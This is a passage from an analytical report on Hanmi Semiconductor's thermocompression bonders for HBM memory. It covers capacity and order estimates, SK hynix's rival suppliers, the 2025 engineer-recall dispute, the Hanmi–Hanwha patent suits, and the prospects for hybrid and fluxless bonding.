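Reported orders suggest the lower machine counts are more accurate. Micron had ordered about 50 bonders by April 2025, and The Elec expected it to order another 20 to 30 in the second half of the year. SK hynix's 2025 orders would cover 18 machines at 3 billion won each or 28 at 2 billion. The total for Hanmi's two main customers would be roughly 90 to 110 machines, excluding Chinese buyers and any machines ordered in 2024 but delivered in 2025.

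The evidence that Hanmi had unused capacity is stronger for the following two quarters. Its total revenue fell by half to 83.0 billion won in the fourth quarter of 2025, then to 50.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Even if it had sold nothing but bonders, selling its full capacity of 66 a quarter would have meant an average price below 1.3 billion won in the fourth quarter and below 0.8 billion in the first. Both prices are implausibly low. Hanmi may have built some machines in early 2026 that it booked as revenue later, but customers were also ordering late.

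Analysts attributed the weakness to customers. In July 2025 차 wrote that Hanmi's main South Korean customer, almost certainly SK hynix, had rescheduled its bonder deliveries, and that some deliveries from Hanmi's competitors had been delayed too. A production problem at Hanmi would not explain its competitors' delays. 차 also cut the estimate of total bonder demand from Hanmi's customers by 10% for 2025 and 26% for 2026. The reasons included SK hynix's cautious expansion and Micron's apparent decision to wait until 2028 to adopt bonding without flux, which would have required more expensive machines.

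In 2025, bonders came closest to stopping production in April, when Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix's plants. SemiAnalysis believed this could have halted shipments within months. However, the cause was a commercial dispute, and the machines at risk were ones SK hynix already had.

### Other limits on HBM output

Making the dies has probably limited HBM output more than stacking them. SemiAnalysis calls TSV tooling the main bottleneck when a memory maker converts ordinary DRAM production to HBM. The maker needs etching machines to cut the holes, deposition and plating machines to fill them, and grinders to thin the wafer until the metal shows on the other side. It also needs temporary bonders, which fix the fragile wafer to a carrier during this work and are not used for stacking. The industry now measures HBM capacity by how many wafers a company can process this way.

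HBM also uses more wafers than ordinary memory. In the 2024 release on TechPowerUp, TrendForce estimated that an HBM die was 35–45% larger than a same-capacity die of DDR5, the standard computer memory, and that HBM's yield was 20–30% lower. If the yield gap is relative, HBM needs about 1.7 to 2.1 times as many wafers for the same amount of usable memory. Stacking causes some of the yield loss, but SemiAnalysis thinks making the wafers is the bigger problem. The TSVs have to carry enough power to the top of the stack, and the memory has to reach its rated speed without overheating.

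More wafers require more factory space, which takes far longer to add than bonders. TrendForce wrote in another release on TechPowerUp that memory makers were cautious about expanding after their losses in 2023, and that Samsung expected to be using all its existing facilities by the end of 2024. In April 2025 SK hynix had almost run out of space for HBM production and could not easily add lines, according to TrendForce. The lack of space would also have reduced its bonder orders.

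Memory makers with space and equipment still need their customers to approve the product. After Nvidia demanded faster HBM4, a delay pushed memory makers' main equipment orders back to the first quarter of 2026, according to 차. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June 2026 that SK hynix, Samsung and Micron had all passed its HBM4 tests and were in mass production, 권 reports. SK hynix placed a large order for Hanmi bonders three days later.

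SK hynix had other reasons to hold back. 임 wrote in July 2025 that Hanmi's main existing customer had delayed investment while it considered when its competitors would enter the HBM market and with how much capacity. By early 2026, some in the industry feared that SK hynix's low spending would delay its HBM4. A lack of installed bonders may therefore have limited SK hynix's HBM4 output for a time, but Hanmi's weak sales then suggest SK hynix could have bought more.

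### The warning of shortages from 2027

In a July 2026 filing on raising shareholder value, Hanmi said that semiconductor equipment could be in short supply from 2027 and that it planned to buy an eighth plant of more than 5,000 pyeong (about 16,500 square metres). 박 (2026) reports both statements in *한미반도체, '창사 최대' 8공장 추진…AI 반도체 슈퍼사이클 선제 대응*.

By September Hanmi had bought a 20,595-square-metre site in Incheon for its eighth plant and decided to invest 130 billion won (Financial News, *"Targeting Taiwan's Packaging Market," HANMI Semiconductor Participates in SEMICON Taiwan*, 2026). Kwak says the plant will be more than six times as large as the seventh, which has a planned floor area of 14,570 square metres (Financial News, *"Leading Next-Generation HBM Bonder" Hanmi Semiconductor Bets 100 Billion Won*, 2025). If he means floor area, the eighth plant will have more than 87,000 square metres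 over several storeys. A plant that large is unlikely to produce much in 2027. The seventh plant should open in the first half of 2027, but Hanmi intends it for hybrid bonders.

Hanmi has an interest in predicting a shortage, because the prospect of one leads customers to order earlier and investors to expect higher profits. Its forecasting record is also poor. In mid-2026 Kwak predicted that the second-quarter rush of bonder orders would accelerate in the second half of the year (EMSNow, *HANMI Semiconductor Expands Presence in U.S. Semiconductor Supply Chain*). Revenue then fell by 28% in the third quarter, although Hanmi says some of it moved into the fourth. *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the possible shortage as a bottleneck for AI chips, but attributes the warning to Hanmi.

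Some independent evidence points to rising demand. According to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places 44.2bn Won TC Bonder Order with Hanmi* (2026), SK hynix aims to raise its DRAM capacity from about 550,000 wafers a month to roughly 1 million by 2030. Its new M15X plant is due to start at 40,000 wafers a month in late 2026 and reach about 80,000 in 2027.

The formula gives a rough upper limit on the bonders M15X would need. 차 gives the size of an HBM4 die as 12.775 by 10.975 millimetres, so a 300-millimetre wafer holds about 450. If M15X used every wafer for HBM4 and every die worked, the plant would make 36 million dies a month. Stacking them would take about 87 machines at 720 bonds an hour, or 208 at 300 an hour. Hanmi could supply either number within a year at its 2024 rate, but supplying 208 would leave few for Micron. SK hynix can also buy from other suppliers and use bonders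 it already owns.

TechInsights forecast slower growth for the whole market, averaging 13% a year from 2025 to 2030, Digital Today reports. If Hanmi's sales grew at that rate for two years, they would rise by 28%. Its nine-month total would go from 122 to about 156 machines at 3 billion won each, or from 183 to about 234 at 2 billion. Only the 234 exceeds the 198 machines that Hanmi could build in nine months at its 2024 rate, and an expansion to 35 a month would cover it. However, TechInsights made the forecast in 2025, before the surge in HBM4 orders.

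If bonders made up 72% of Hanmi's revenue, as they did in the second quarter of 2025, and sold for 3 billion won each, Hanmi sold about 60 in the record second quarter of 2026, close to its 2024 capacity of 66 a quarter. On the same assumptions, it sold only about 43 in the third quarter. Hanmi has also begun selling bonders for packaging AI processors, and these may compete with HBM bonders for factory space. A bonder shortage is therefore possible in 2027, particularly if Hanmi never completed its 2025 expansion. But SK hynix's June 2026 order had a 12-week delivery period, which gives little sign that a shortage had begun by then.

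## Rival bonders and hybrid bonding as substitutes

A memory maker that wants to depend less on Hanmi can buy TC bonders from another company or switch to hybrid bonding. SK hynix has bought from two of Hanmi's rivals since 2024. Memory makers have repeatedly delayed switching to hybrid bonding, which needs a different machine.

### How SK hynix added suppliers

A second source is an additional supplier that a buyer approves to avoid depending on a single one. Approval is slow because the buyer has to check that the new machine's stacks are as good as the old one's. The supplier may first provide a demonstration machine, as ASMPT reportedly did for Micron in 2024. The machine must pass a final quality test before the buyer places a volume order.

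Hanwha Semitech was best known for machines that place components on circuit boards at high speed. It started developing a TC bonder in 2020, according to 권, and passed SK hynix's final test in March 2025 (Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Semitek signs TC Bonder contract for SK Hynix HBM manufacturing*). Two orders of equal size followed within two weeks, based on dates in Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Hits New Low Amid 'Competitor Emergence'*. A third came in May (Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Semitek Opens Technology Center Next to SK Hynix*).

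The Asia Business Daily dates the end of Hanmi's exclusive position in 12-high HBM3E to early 2025, but TrendForce, citing The Elec, reports that SK hynix had already ordered dozens of ASMPT bonders for that product in October 2024. DIGITIMES's *NEWS TAGGED HANMI*, a list of dated headlines, mentions an order for 30 machines that month, which is probably the same order.

| Date | Supplier | SK hynix order (billion won) | Machines | Source |
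|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | ASMPT | not public | about 30 | DIGITIMES |
| 14 March 2025 | Hanwha | 21.0 | about 6 | Asia Business Daily |
| 27 March 2025 | Hanwha | 21.0 | about 6 | Asia Business Daily |
| 16 May 2025 | Hanwha | 38.5 | not public | Asia Business Daily |
| November 2025 | ASMPT | about 30 | 7 | TrendForce |

A bonder that passes the test for one product may not be used for the next. According to The Elec's sources, in December 2025 SK hynix was using about 50 TC bonders for HBM4, roughly half of them from ASMPT and none from Hanwha. The rest presumably came from Hanmi. ASMPT was therefore the more important alternative to Hanmi for HBM4, although Hanwha's orders had drawn more attention.

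The same sources expected SK hynix to order around 100 more bonders in March 2026. Hanmi's disclosed SK hynix contracts for the first half of 2026 would cover only about 18 machines at 3 billion won each. Either SK hynix bought far fewer than 100 in that period or its other suppliers received most of the orders.

### The dispute of spring 2025

Hanmi responded to Hanwha's first orders with tougher terms. DIGITIMES reported a 25% price rise for Hanmi's bonders on 2 April 2025, and on 18 April that Hanmi was also ending free maintenance. Hanmi then recalled about 60 engineers from SK hynix's plants. DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix-Hanmi alliance fractures as Korean memory giant seeks new suppliers* called the withdrawal unprecedented for the equipment industry and noted that memory makers normally keep several suppliers.

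Many in the industry saw the recall as a protest against the Hanwha deal. *The TC Bonder Drama* (Wang, 2025) summarises The Elec's commercial explanation, which is that Hanmi wanted to concentrate on Micron because it was placing large, profitable orders. Micron's film process also needs more expensive equipment, which might explain why Hanmi asked SK hynix to pay more. Both explanations could be true, since Hanmi had less to lose by confronting SK hynix once it had Micron's orders.

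SK hynix responded by looking for alternatives to all of the more than ten types of equipment it bought from Hanmi, according to a Financial News report cited in TrendForce's *The TC Bonder Dispute* (2025). The newspaper's sources thought hybrid bonding was the deeper reason. SK hynix expected to need it for taller stacks, and Hanmi had never mass-produced hybrid bonders.

The two companies settled in May, when SK hynix ordered bonders from both Hanmi and Hanwha. DIGITIMES's *Hanmi engineers return to SK Hynix*, published on 28 May, reported Hanmi's confirmation that its engineers were going back. A day earlier, Hanwha had opened a service centre beside SK hynix's Icheon site.

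Hanmi got the larger of the two May orders but did not regain its exclusive position. Its shares had already hit a new low in March, which Asia Business Daily linked to Hanwha's orders and to Hanmi's own first-quarter results. It is unclear whether SK hynix ever paid the higher prices. Hong's estimate of about 15 machines in the May order assumes a price of 3 billion won each, so it is not evidence of what SK hynix paid.

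SK hynix remained free to choose its suppliers, though it went without Hanmi's on-site engineers for several weeks and paid Hanwha about 3.5 billion won per machine. Hanwha gained its first large customer for TC bonders.

In April 2025 the South Korean outlet DealSite reported that Samsung was considering working with Hanmi to improve HBM3E yields. Relations between the two had soured after a 2011 patent dispute involving Semes. Samsung Electro-Mechanics' order in October 2026 suggests that Hanmi's relations with the wider Samsung group have improved, but the order was for cutting machines rather than bonders.

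By then Hanmi and SK hynix appeared to be on good terms again. SK hynix had placed its large HBM4 order in June and had given Hanmi a plaque of appreciation, according to coverage of Hanmi's third-quarter results. SK hynix was still buying from several suppliers.

### The patent suits

Hanmi sued Hanwha in December 2024, three months before Hanwha's first order from SK hynix. It claims Hanwha copied patented features of its machines, including a layout with two modules and four bonding heads. In May 2025 Hanwha asked South Korea's patent tribunal to cancel two of Hanmi's patents. Hanwha filed its own infringement suit that autumn, over technology reportedly related to HBM3E bonders (Tsai and Kuo, *Hanwha Semitech and Hanmi Semiconductor escalate HBM equipment patent dispute*).

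Hanwha's suit seeks damages and an order to stop the alleged infringement of three patents on handling flux. The patents cover a way to check that the flux is evenly spread, the wavelength of light used for the check, and a squeegee that levels the flux. Hanwha argues that Hanmi's white inspection light infringes because white light contains blue wavelengths. Hanmi replies that using white light is a different technique from using a specific blue wavelength.

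SK hynix's MR-MUF process relies on flux, so a Hanwha victory would probably matter most for the machines Hanmi sells to SK hynix. A Hanmi victory could make it harder for SK hynix to use Hanwha as a supplier. ASMPT is not a party to either suit.

Hanmi and Hanwha argued over TC bonder patents in a Seoul court in July 2026 (Wang, 2026, *Hanmi, Hanwha clash in court over HBM equipment patents*). In October they agreed to mediation, which the patent tribunal had suggested. The court then postponed a hearing in Hanwha's suit on 3 November, at which each side was to spend an hour explaining the technology.

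Neither infringement suit had a reported ruling by that date. A mediated agreement would have the same legal force as a court settlement, but neither side admits infringement by entering mediation. 권 describes a precedent from June 2025, when two other South Korean equipment makers agreed through mediation to share patent rights, resume a supply contract and develop technology together. If Hanmi and Hanwha fail to agree, the lawsuits can continue.

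### Hanwha's results in 2026

TC bonders returned Hanwha Semitech to profit in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Hanwha Semitech expands packaging tools as TCB turns profitable* (Fan, 2026). In the third quarter, its revenue rose 56.2% from a year earlier to 169.8 billion won, and its operating profit was 37.3 billion won, according to *김동선 '반도체 승부수'…한화비전 3분기 영업익 1026억* (권, 2026). Sales of chip equipment rose from 35.5 billion won in the second quarter to 84.8 billion in the third.

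Much of that increase came from equipment for panel-level packaging, which packages chips on rectangular panels instead of round wafers so that a factory can process more at once. Hanwha began recording substantial revenue from these machines in the third quarter. The published results do not separate this revenue from TC bonder sales, so the growth in chip equipment is weak evidence of Hanwha's progress against Hanmi.

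Hanwha's chip-equipment sales in the second quarter were 35.5 billion won. Even if all of that had come from TC bonders, at 3.5 billion won each, Hanwha would have sold only about ten. The corresponding estimate for Hanmi is about 60.

### How hybrid bonding works

Hybrid bonding joins both the copper of two dies and the insulator around it. Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues (2026), two of whom work for the Dutch hybrid bonder maker Besi, describe the process in *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding*. The chip manufacturer first forms copper pads in a layer of insulator, usually silicon oxide, on each surface. It then polishes both surfaces extremely flat, cleans them and activates them, often with plasma, so that they will stick together.

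The bonder then aligns the two pieces to well under a micrometre and brings them together at room temperature. Weak forces between molecules immediately hold the insulators together. Heating then strengthens this bond and joins the copper pads.

Polishing leaves the copper slightly below the insulator, and the depth has to be right. Copper expands when it heats up, which closes the gap between facing pads. Chen and Gupta (2025), in *YAP+*, a model of hybrid-bonding yield, express this as a condition on h, the combined height of two facing pads relative to the insulator:

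ζ₋ < h < ζ₊

The value of h is negative when the pads are recessed. If h is below the lower limit, the copper cannot expand enough to make a good joint. Above the upper limit, the expanding copper can push the insulators apart.

Hybrid bonding makes stacks thinner because it leaves no bumps and no gaps to fill. SK hynix's 8-high stack had gaps of 15 µm. Sixteen gaps of that size would take up 240 µm, nearly a third of the height HBM4 allows, although makers of taller stacks probably use smaller gaps. Removing the filling should also help heat escape.

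Hybrid bonding also allows connections to be much closer together. Bumps spaced 40 µm apart, as in the 2021 test stack, give 625 connections per square millimetre. Chen and Gupta put hybrid bonding at 10,000 to 1 million, or a spacing of 10 µm down to 1 µm. The Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC has already reached 6 µm, according to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026*.

### Why it is difficult and expensive

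Dust is a far bigger problem in hybrid bonding than in thermocompression. A particle just 1 µm thick can hold the surfaces apart and leave a void hundreds of micrometres wide, enough to disconnect many pads. Cutting, grinding, polishing, and picking up and placing dies all produce particles.

Hybrid bonding also makes alignment harder. Besi's Datacon 8800 Chameo has a specified error of less than 0.2 µm, compared with the 2 µm listed for Hanmi's TC bonders. Bending a thin die so that its centre touches first lets contact spread outward without trapping air, but it also stretches the die and moves its pads out of position. Woychik and colleagues add that the edges become more likely to separate as the number of layers grows.

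Faults compound across layers in hybrid bonding, as they do in thermocompression, but each layer can have far more connections. Suppose each layer has 10,000 pads that must all work, with no spares, and one pad in a million fails at random. About 99% of layers would be good, but only 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 85% of 16-high stacks would be.

A manufacturer could avoid handling single dies by bonding whole wafers together. This is faster and more accurate, and Woychik and colleagues consider it attractive for memory. However, the manufacturer can no longer leave out bad dies. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked and the faults fell at random, only about 19% (0.9¹⁶) of 16-high stacks would have no bad dies. Wafer bonding would remove the need for machines that place one die at a time, such as Hanmi's.

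Heat is another obstacle to hybrid bonding. *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing* (Chiang, 2026) lists it alongside dishing, the hollows that polishing leaves in the copper. A TC bonder reaches a similar temperature, but only for seconds at a time.

### The height limit and the argument over timing

JEDEC's relaxed height limit of 775 µm removed the most urgent reason to switch to hybrid bonding. The limit is 55 µm higher than SK hynix's earlier 8-high stack, which left room for extra dies and the bumps between them. JEDEC's release does not state the height; the 775 µm figure comes from press reports, as Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* notes.

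Hanmi's chairman, Kwak Dong Shin, argued in July 2025 that TC bonders would be good enough for HBM4 and HBM5. He said a hybrid bonder cost over 10 billion won, more than twice as much as Hanmi's TC bonders (TrendForce, *Hanmi Reportedly Eyes Hybrid Bonders by 2027*, 2025). At the usual estimate of 3 billion won for a TC bonder, a hybrid bonder costs more than three times as much. A factory would also need more polishing, plasma and cleaning equipment for hybrid bonding.

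The argument for adopting hybrid bonding sooner is based on taller memory stacks. Financial News reported that thermocompression has yield problems beyond 16 layers, and that hybrid bonding would improve yields and reduce signal loss. Samsung planned to start trial production of HBM4 with hybrid bonding by the end of 2025, and its subsidiary Semes was developing the machines. Besi already had a strong position in hybrid bonders, while LG Electronics and Hanwha were developing their own.

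Each company's view matches what it sells. Kwak was defending Hanmi's main product while Hanmi had no hybrid bonder on the market. Yet ten days after his remarks appeared, Hanmi announced a 100 billion won investment in hybrid bonding, and a company representative said next-generation tall stacks would require it (Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Invests 100 Billion KRW in Hybrid Bonder Development*). The two positions are compatible if Hanmi expects the switch to hybrid bonding only with HBM6, the generation for which it is designing its hybrid bonder.

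Kwak has been right about HBM4 so far. In mid-2025 industry sources expected Samsung to use hybrid bonding for HBM4 and SK hynix to follow with HBM4E, the next version. By July 2026 both companies were reportedly likely to leave hybrid bonding out of HBM4 because of the relaxed height rules, according to TechNews' *JEDEC 放寬 HBM 厚度規範，傳三星、SK 海力士延後導入混合鍵合技術* (2026). *Hybrid Bonding Was HBM4's Headline Upgrade* (Zafar, 2026) reports that they still wanted better cooling and were considering separate heat-dissipation devices as a stopgap.

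SK hynix has the clearest plan for bonding future generations of HBM. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, it postponed hybrid bonding to HBM5 and extended MR-MUF through Nvidia's Rubin generation of processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. That would keep HBM4E on microbumps. The company is nevertheless preparing early for hybrid bonding (Yu 2026, *SK hynix hybrid bonding push signals next phase of HBM packaging race*).

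Samsung's plans for HBM4E are less clear. Micron apparently intends to wait until 2028 even to adopt fluxless bonding, so it is unlikely to adopt hybrid bonding much sooner. In April 2025, TrendForce wrote that the major HBM makers had all confirmed hybrid bonding for 20-high HBM5. By August 2026, Chiang was reporting that cost and process control could delay hybrid bonding beyond HBM5.

### Fluxless bonding and Hanmi's next machines

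Fluxless bonding is a smaller change than hybrid bonding because it keeps both the microbumps and the TC bonder. The machine removes oxide from the solder without liquid flux, so it leaves no flux residue to clean out of the narrow gaps between dies. ASMPT sells a version called active oxide removal. Hanmi planned to launch its own fluxless bonder in 2025, but Micron, a likely early customer, apparently decided to wait.

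Hanmi is also developing the Wide TC Bonder for HBM5 and HBM6. Its name suggests it will handle larger dies. If it works well enough, memory makers could keep using thermocompression for longer. Both its launch and Hanmi's plans for hybrid bonding have been delayed.

| Project | Earlier target | Latest target | Source for latest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid bonder | 2026 | End of 2027 | Asia Business Daily |
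| Hybrid bonder factory | Completion in second half of 2026 | Operation in first half of 2027 | 박 |
| Wide TC Bonder | Second half of 2026 | 2027 | Chiang |

Komachine's company directory entry, *hanmi semiconductor*, gives the earlier Wide TC Bonder date, and *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch* (Chiang, 2026) gives the later one. Hanmi also planned to show a prototype of its second-generation hybrid bonder by the end of 2026. It is working with TES, a South Korean equipment company that contributes plasma, thin-film and cleaning technology.

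These delays matter less while memory makers are also postponing hybrid bonding. But if SK hynix adopts it for HBM5 as planned, Hanmi will have to compete with Besi and others that have more experience. Hanmi's new factory gives it some protection if the switch comes later, because the company plans to build advanced TC and fluxless bonders there as well as hybrid bonders.
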